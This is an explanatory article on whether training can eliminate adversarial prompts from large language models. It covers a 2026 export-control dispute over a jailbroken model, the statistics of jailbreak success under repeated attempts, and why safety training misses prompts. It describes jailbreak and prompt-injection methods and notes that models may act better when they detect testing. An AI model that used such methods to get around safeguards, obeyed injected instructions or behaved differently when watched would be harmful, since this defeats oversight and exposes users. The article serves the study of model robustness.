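# Whether adversarial prompts can be eliminated from large language models through training

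## What are adversarial prompts, and what would eliminating them mean?

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes an AI model do what its developers trained it not to do. The term is mostly used for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but people keep finding ways to ask that get an answer anyway. Developers then train the models further or add safeguards around them, and people find new adversarial prompts. Researchers have worked on the underlying problem for more than a decade, first in image recognition and later in language. In June 2026, the problem also became a matter of US export policy.

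### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model to date. In the launch post, Anthropic warned that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a method of making such prompts, that lets a user get around a model's safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5, for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

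The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested 13 billion dollars in Anthropic. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* covers an open letter in which dozens of security practitioners made the same point. One of them, Katie Moussouris, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her and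 said it showed ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

The administration saw it very differently. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. A source close to Anthropic, cited in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

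Accounts also differ on what the government wanted. Sacks wrote that the administration would like to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Citing reporting by WIRED, Park (2026) writes in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* that Anthropic had to make the model impossible to jailbreak before officials would approve its release. Patching one known technique takes a few weeks, but nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak.

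In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance to adversarial prompts was "not currently possible for any model provider". By 30 June it was calling this "probably impossible" for any AI model. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it was widely agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks. AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI guardrails at the hacker conference DEF CON, made the strongest claim in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*, that the weakness is a fundamental limitation of the technology. Better training might still achieve perfect resistance if it is merely out of reach today, but not if the limitation is fundamental. A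 long record of failures is not enough to establish that it is.

The dispute ended without settling the point. Anthropic trained a new classifier, separate from the model, that screens the model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to analyse and approve the model. The officials accepted a model on which one known method nearly always fails, whatever they had first asked for.

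### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. A prompt is the sequence of tokens that the model receives. In a chat product the prompt holds more than the user's last message: it usually includes standing instructions from the developer, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any document or web page that the model has opened. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of many small steps:

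$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Good and bad behaviour alike come out of these conditional probabilities, which depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Most of the training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and code and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document. It also contains a good deal of dangerous knowledge and has no particular tendency to refuse.

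Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. To make an assistant, developers collect conversations in which the assistant answers ordinary questions well and declines harmful ones, and they train the model to reproduce those answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards responses that score well. A common version maximises

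$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before this stage began, and KL measures how far apart the two have drifted. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without some such penalty the model tends to find odd responses that please the reward model and nobody else. Developers now often use AI models in place of some of the human raters. Safety training covers all of this, so long as it comes after pretraining and its purpose is to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave well.

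The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other response. It has no rule that checks a request against a list of forbidden topics. Safety training has made "I can't help with that" very probable after the prompts in the training set and after other prompts that the model treats similarly. Developers don't specify which other prompts those are. An adversarial prompt is one that the model doesn't treat similarly, for a task that it still knows how to do.

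### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, an outsider places hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's inbox may read an email containing instructions to forward private files, and if it obeys, the stranger who sent the email has taken control of it.

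The two make different demands on training. The problem with a successful jailbreak is usually the content of the response, since working attack code is dangerous whoever asked for it. Forwarding a file is an ordinary task for an assistant, and it is wrong in the inbox case only because the instruction came from the wrong person. The model therefore has to learn to track where instructions come from, even though it receives the user's words and the stranger's words in one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model has to learn what the markers mean, and it learns this as imperfectly as it learns everything else.

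Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviours with a single method. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it launched. An external bug bounty had produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic still knew of none at the end of June, but expected people to find many narrower ones.

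The company put Amazon's technique in the lowest class, as a "minor" jailbreak. It had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests it believed harmless, as a safety margin, and it thought the technique had only got requests within that margin past the filters. Sacks and Moussouris each drew the line somewhere else. They could disagree because a prompt is adversarial only relative to some specification of bad behaviour. In computer security that specification is hard to write, because attackers and defenders both begin by looking for a program's flaws.

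### Three meanings of "eliminate"

Suppose that everyone agreed on what counts as bad behaviour. A promise to eliminate adversarial prompts could still mean at least three things.

In the strict sense, eliminating adversarial prompts means that none exist. If $B(x)$ is the probability that the model behaves badly on prompt $x$, then $B(x)$ must stay below some tiny threshold $\tau$ for every prompt the model can accept. (The threshold is above zero because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so $B(x)$ is never quite zero.) Taken literally, an "unjailbreakable" model is one that meets this standard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. No feasible amount of trial and error can therefore confirm that a model meets the standard, though a single bad prompt is enough to show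 that it doesn't.

In the budget sense, eliminating adversarial prompts means that an attacker with stated resources cannot find one, even if some exist. The resources might be hours of expert work, money, a number of attempts, or knowledge of how the model works inside. Other branches of security already use this standard. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is considered secure if guessing the key would take longer than anyone has. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was similar. The company wanted universal jailbreaks to be so slow and expensive to produce that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Claims about a budget go out of date, however, because automated attackers get cheaper and other people can reuse a published jailbreak with almost no effort.

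In the rate sense, elimination means that failures are rare on a stated distribution of prompts $D$, so that the average of $B(x)$ over prompts drawn from $D$ is below some stated $\varepsilon$. Most published test results are of this type, including the figure of over 99% for the repaired Fable 5, where $D$ consists of uses of a single technique. Such a number means very little without its distribution. Strict elimination would guarantee a low rate on every distribution, since an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, but a low rate on one distribution does not imply strict elimination.

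Suppose that a model refuses every harmful request unless the prompt contains one particular meaningless sequence of ten tokens, in which case it complies with anything. There are $10^{50}$ sequences of that length, so a tester who drew a billion prompts from ordinary traffic would not expect to find this one. The measured failure rate would be zero, and the true rate would be too low for any test to detect, so the model passes in the rate sense for any $\varepsilon$ a customer might choose. It still fails in the strict sense, because anyone who has the sequence can get it to comply with any request.

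Whether the invented model passes in the budget sense depends on how the attacker can search. Blind guessing would take about $10^{50}$ attempts, which is infeasible. But if the attacker could tell from small changes in the model's output when each successive token was right, the search would take at most 100,000 guesses for each of ten positions. A computer could easily make those million guesses in an afternoon.

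The events of June were a milder example of the same pattern. Before the launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 on harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, each in a single message. The model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Amazon's report reached the government within days of the release. The two results are compatible because the partner measured the compliance rate on one set of prompts, and Amazon's researchers were free to try others.

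### The model and the system around it

Whether training can eliminate adversarial prompts is a question about a model's weights, but most public claims about robustness, including nearly all of those in the Fable 5 dispute, are about the whole system in which a model is deployed. In Fable 5's system, filters screen the conversation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a filter intervenes, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic to look for misuse. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, so whatever makes Fable 5 safer to release lies outside the weights they share.

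During launch week, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's response that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic added that coaxing a model past its own refusals was a longstanding limitation of nearly all large language models, and that doing so left the separate filters working. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but Anthropic concedes a great deal about training, because a prompt that gets the model past its trained refusals is an adversarial prompt whether or not a filter catches the output.

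In June, Anthropic stopped the Amazon technique with a new filter, so the figure of over 99% describes the whole system and doesn't show how the model would respond on its own. Filters are also trained. They make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts, so the same questions apply to filters as to the model. Monitoring can detect an attack and shut it down however many adversarial prompts remain, so a company can truthfully report very little misuse of a model even if the model's own refusals are easy to get around.

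## Why can a model pass every test and still fail an attacker?

A test like the one Fable 5 passed before its launch estimates a model's average performance over a set of prompts, while an attacker looks for a prompt on which the model fails. Statistics can partly answer how far worst-case performance can fall below the average and whether more training data must narrow that gap, and some of the answer isn't specific to language models.

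### Three kinds of error

As before, let $B(x)$ be the probability that the model behaves badly on prompt $x$. Suppose the developer trains the model on prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and then draws one response to each. The training error is the share of these responses that are bad:

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the model behaves badly on $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model can bring this number to zero by memorising its examples, so a low training error is weak evidence about any other prompt.

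The test error is the probability of bad behaviour on a fresh prompt from a stated distribution $D$:

$$E_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[B(x)]$$

Testers estimate it with held-out prompts, which come from $D$ but which the developer kept out of training.

For the worst-case error there is no averaging over prompts. An attacker picks the prompt from a set $A$ of allowed prompts, and

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A} B(x)$$

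The gap is the difference $E_{\text{worst}} - E_{\text{test}}$. It can't be negative as long as $A$ contains every prompt that $D$ can produce.

In image recognition, where researchers first studied the gap closely, $A$ was small and clearly defined. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A program could calculate which small changes would most increase the model's error, and it reliably found very bad inputs. With language models, researchers almost always let $A$ contain every possible prompt. Harm has no formal definition, text changes in discrete steps, and when the paper was written, human experts were better than automated search at finding the worst prompts. Training data also cover so much of the internet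 that almost no test set is truly held out any more. A published worst-case figure for a language model is therefore only the worst anyone has found, and the true value may be higher.

### Too few tests, the wrong tests, or an opponent

A low measured error can mislead because the tester ran too few tests. A failure that occurs once in a million prompts will probably not turn up among a thousand. This is the easiest problem to fix in principle, since more tests from the same distribution will eventually expose the failure.

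A model can also pass because the tests differ from the conditions an attacker exploits. VentureBeat cited an example from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Running more tests in the coding environment would not have revealed that weakness. Even a small change to a prompt can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Some models can also recognise when they are being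 tested, and may then behave better than they do in normal use.

An attacker causes a different problem, which remains even if the tester has the right distribution and unlimited samples. The tester would then know $E_{\text{test}}$ exactly, but could not tell from that average whether there was a prompt as rare as the ten-token sequence imagined earlier. If an attacker finds such a prompt and posts it online, other people can copy it into ordinary traffic, which shifts the distribution for everybody.

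### A boundary on a line

A toy problem isolates the effect of more training data. Every request is a number between 0 and 1. Requests above some point $\theta$ are harmful and the rest are harmless. The learner isn't given $\theta$, only $n$ random requests with correct labels. It places a boundary halfway between the highest harmless example and the lowest harmful one, then refuses every request above that boundary.

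The training error is zero because every example lies on the correct side. The nearest example on each side of $\theta$ is typically about $1/n$ away, and the point halfway between them is about $1/(2n)$ from $\theta$ on average. If new requests are spread evenly over the interval, the test error equals this distance. With 1,000 examples the learner gets about one new request in 2,000 wrong, and with 10,000 examples about one in 20,000.

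The worst-case error stays at 1 as $n$ grows. The model gives the wrong answer at any point between the learned boundary and the true one, and more data shorten this interval without closing it. Meanwhile, the test error goes to 0, so the gap defined above widens.

A short interval is also quick to find. With 1,000 examples, random guessing would take about 2,000 tries to land in it. Someone who can tell harmful requests from harmless ones can find it in about 11 tries by starting with one request that the learner answers and one that it refuses, testing the point halfway between them, and continuing to halve the distance.

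About half of the time, the learned boundary falls below $\theta$, and the only mistakes are refusals of harmless requests. A cautious developer could guarantee this by setting the boundary at the highest harmless example. The learner would then never answer a harmful request, but it would needlessly refuse about $1/n$ of all requests. Anthropic made a similar trade when it set Fable 5's filters to block some requests it thought harmless. The trade eliminates harmful answers in the toy problem only because the developer knows in advance that harm begins at a single cut.

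On a grid of 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of a continuous line, there is a last harmless point and a first harmful one. A learner whose samples include both can find the exact rule, which has zero worst-case error. After 10,000 random samples, the chance that either point is still missing is below 1 in 10,000. So finite data don't by themselves make adversarial prompts inevitable. It depends on whether the learner finds the exact rule or only a very good approximation to it.

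Like the grid, the set of possible prompts is finite, but it is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. A developer who had labelled a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{30}$.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how harmful prompts are distributed as well as on how many prompts there are. If the $10^{100}$ prompts could be ordered so that all the harmless ones came before all the harmful ones, a learner that chose its own examples could find the exact boundary by repeated halving after 333 of them. If instead every prompt's label were independent of all the others, the learner would need to see every label. Real requests lie somewhere between these extremes. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, so there is a great deal of regularity to learn, but nobody can write the rule down,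 and two prompts that ask for the same thing may have no tokens in common. Theorists have worked out how many more examples a learner needs to be robust as well as accurate for some simple classification problems, but nobody has done this for refusing harmful requests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model gets through 100,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. For $n$ tests the cut-off is

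$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which here is 3 in 100,000. That is a strong result for most products. Applied to a billion requests a day from the same distribution, it still allows 30,000 failures a day.

Suppose the true rate is lower, at 1 in 100,000. The tester then had a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Someone who makes 100,000 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

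$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

and with 300,000 tries the probability rises to 95%. This attacker needs no insight into the model, only patience or a script.

The attempts have to be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts can differ only through random variation in the prompt or randomness in the model and its defences. Without either, the hundred-thousandth attempt gets the same refusal as the first.

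Language models usually generate responses with some randomness, and Angell and colleagues tested how much this alone helps an attacker. They gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models that had gone through safety training. For each request, they first generated one response by always choosing the most probable token. They then drew 10,000 random responses to each request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful response.

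| Model | Harmful on the single most probable response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many of these requests, safety training had made harmful responses rare but had not eliminated them. The size of the effect is less certain, because the responses were judged by another AI model, which can make mistakes. With 10,000 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would report a success for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, 50% when a language model graded the content, and 42% in an informal review by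 hand. In Biroli (2026), *Escaping Alignment*, people checked a sample of 500 responses without knowing how the automatic judges had scored them. They agreed with 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of another's. Repetition does work, but automatic scores can exaggerate how well, and they do so more as the number of attempts increases.

### Many tries on many requests

The calculation with 100,000 tries assumed the same failure rate for every request. Published tests usually report an average over many requests, and models with the same average can respond very differently to a persistent attacker. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt at getting help with chemical weapons would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. If every request had a 1.4% chance of succeeding on each try, about half of all requests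 would succeed within 50 tries. If 1.4% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, trying each request 50 times would produce no more successful requests than trying each once.

Real models fall between these two cases. In a graphical setting, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If that rate had applied equally in every case, the chance of a breach would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt. The measured figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the attack must have worked easily in some cases and hardly ever in others. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

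In the best-known experiment on repeated attempts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, with random surface changes to the text, until they got a harmful response. They checked by hand every response their automatic grader flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, but with 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%, and GPT-4o reached 89%.

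On GPT-4o, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 22 times as many requests as 500 repetitions of the plain wording. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which variations worked, and when they resent a successful text prompt, it worked only about 30% of the time. They concluded that the method exploits randomness rather than finding dependable weaknesses.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but later researchers have kept returning to the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests broken within $N$ tries, roughly followed a power law:

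$$-\log(\text{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. With $b = 0.3$, halving that share takes about ten times as many tries. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 text variations and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They underestimated the rate for the models that turned out most vulnerable.

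A power law is surprising here. If a model complies with request $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, the chance that it refuses all $N$ tries is $(1-p_i)^N$, which shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data from the 2024 experiment and confirmed that individual requests follow this exponential pattern. The power law appears only in the average over requests with different failure rates.

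The derivation is short. Let $f(p)$ describe how the failure rates are spread over the requests, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $C p^{b-1}$. For large $N$ only the very small rates matter, and for those $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\, C p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

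where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant once $b$ is fixed. In words, the requests that survive $N$ tries are mostly those with failure rates below about $1/N$, and the share of such requests shrinks like $N^{-b}$. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, 10% of requests survive nine tries. If every request has a rate of one half, which gives the same average, only 0.2% do.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse, that under mild conditions the failure rates must pile up near zero in this way whenever the average follows a power law. This connection also explained an exception in the 2024 results. Llama 3 8B had failed faster than any power law because every request broke it within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

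In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They assumed that the failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimated its two parameters from 100 tries per request. Their forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also showed that a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong when an attacker keeps trying. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

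The curve can change shape when the attacker does more than repeat. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked at Harvard's Kempner Institute on attacks that add a specially optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. They sampled several Llama and OLMo models repeatedly, with and without such strings. Without them, the unbroken share fell slowly, as a power law. With them it could fall exponentially. Their formula covers both cases:

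$$\text{unbroken share after } N \text{ samples} \;\sim\; C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

Here $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest probability of a safe response that any request reaches or approaches. If some requests have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum failure rate, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential soon dominates. With a minimum of 1%, fewer than one request in 20,000 gets only safe responses in 1,000 samples.

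The crossover depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, results for Llama-3.2-3B deviated sharply from the power law, while those for the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends across models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods and two sets of harmful requests.

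Biroli disputes both laws. He ran up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful requests on small open models, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than to its text. The exponent $b$ rose from about 0.1 after two variations to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of settling. He also thinks the crossover occurs because the list of requests is finite. Once an attack has almost certainly succeeded on every request but the hardest, the average depends on that one request, and the chance that every attempt at it has failed falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. When he repeated the analysis with more requests, the crossover came later.

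This objection is hard to dismiss. A stronger attack raises all the failure rates, so it exhausts a fixed list of requests sooner. With only a few hundred requests, that would look much like the crossover Halder and colleagues describe. A much longer list would help to tell the two apart. Biroli's own curve assumes a bell-shaped spread in the logarithm of the failure rates. Using results from 100 variations, it predicted the results at 10,000 more accurately than the Beta distribution did, but he tested it only on models of at most 9 billion parameters. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off, to four types of attack.

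For a developer, the underlying failure rates matter more than which curve fits. If every request has some chance of getting a harmful response, enough independent tries will eventually get one for each request, whichever curve is right. Cutting a request's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million doesn't strictly eliminate the problem, but it means an attacker needs 10,000 times as many tries on average, which gives a provider that monitors its traffic a fair chance of noticing.

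### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Measuring a rate of 1 in a million by waiting for failures takes millions of samples for each prompt. Angell and colleagues found a shortcut for developers who have access to the model's weights. They make a deliberately unsafe copy by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance, and draw responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the copy. Harmful responses are now common, so they correct for that:

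$$\hat{B}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_j \mid x)}{q(y_j \mid x)}\, h(y_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a response under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe copy, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is a thousand times as likely under the copy as under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000.

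That gives the failure rate for one prompt. A developer who has tested perhaps 1,000 prompts before releasing a model also wants to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

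Their method begins with the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if every response so far has been a refusal. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which stretches out the very small probabilities. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ becomes a nearly straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The point where the line reaches a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

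To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the method to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

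In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real jailbreak, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's full responses to 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would produce that piece more than half the time. They also forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under the worst of a set of ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions companies use to adapt a model to their product. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

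These forecasts can largely make up for having too few tests, but not for a change of distribution, because Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. The largest deployment they simulated was also only about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of requests a day. Their simulated attackers never learned from a refusal. Biroli's model has the same limitation, because its attackers vary a prompt at random instead of improving it step by step.

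An attacker who learns from each attempt doesn't draw prompts from a fixed distribution, so the rare cases in a test set are a poor guide to what that attacker will find. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to attack those models.

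## Why does safety training miss some prompts?

An attacker who learns from each refusal still has to find a prompt that safety training has missed. Researchers have looked for the cause of these misses in the training method and in the changes that training makes inside the model. Developers can replace a poor training method, but if the cause lies in how language models work, better training may only make the remaining prompts harder to find.

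### Conflicting aims

A safety-trained model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that many jailbreaks work by bringing these aims into conflict, a problem it called competing objectives. A prompt can include an innocent-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses, and sometimes the model follows the instruction instead of refusing.

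To test the idea, the researchers compared attacks with altered versions of them, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. One attack set rules for the reply that a normal refusal would break, and GPT-4 complied with 8 of the 32 requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, it complied with none. In a similar comparison, it complied with 7 requests under the original attack and 2 under the altered version. The numbers are small, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

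Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to solve the problem, because they traced it to the training objective. The objective for reinforcement learning given earlier rewards a high score $r$ and penalises drift from the earlier model $\pi_0$. The model that maximises it exactly is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a harmful response scores $10\beta$ lower than a refusal. Training then cuts the odds of the harmful response, relative to the refusal, by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A prompt that raises the same odds 22,000-fold in the earlier model cancels the effect, as long as the scores stay the same. A lower $\beta$ or a harsher score makes such a prompt harder to find, but no finite value makes the harmful response impossible. (Some theorists reach a related conclusion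 by treating a model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour.) Real training only approximates this optimum, and on unfamiliar prompts it may be far from it.

Developers can still train a model to put safety first in particular conflicts. Every role-play attack in the 2023 test failed against Claude v1.3, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but Claude also refused a harmless request framed the same way. It was still vulnerable to other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. The tension will last as long as one model has to follow strangers' instructions and refuse some of them, but how often it leads to failure depends on the training.

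### Abilities that safety training doesn't reach

Wei and colleagues also proposed a kind of failure, mismatched generalisation, that doesn't require conflicting training objectives. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in settings where it has never seen an example of a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand requests written in a common computer encoding, and it gave harmful answers to only 3% of them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% because it could read the encoding.

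Few people write to a chatbot in code. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) studied prompts in ordinary language in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* For each of 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark, they used other models to generate about 1,000 natural-sounding questions on the same subject. They didn't ask those models for jailbreaks or adjust the questions in response to refusals.

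GPT-4o refused all 100 original questions. For 89 of them, an automatic judge rated the response to at least one new question unsafe, compared with 67 for plain paraphrases. On average, only about 36 of the 1,000 new questions for each original got an unsafe response, so GPT-4o had a fairly low error rate on the new questions but still failed at least once on almost every subject.

As in the tests with repeated attempts, rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the figure of 89. But for each of 68 subjects, at least ten new questions worked. If the model never failed, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 1,000 would almost never report that many successes for a subject. Some of the questions had also drifted from the original request. In a separate check on GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as the researchers required the wording to stay closer in meaning to the original.

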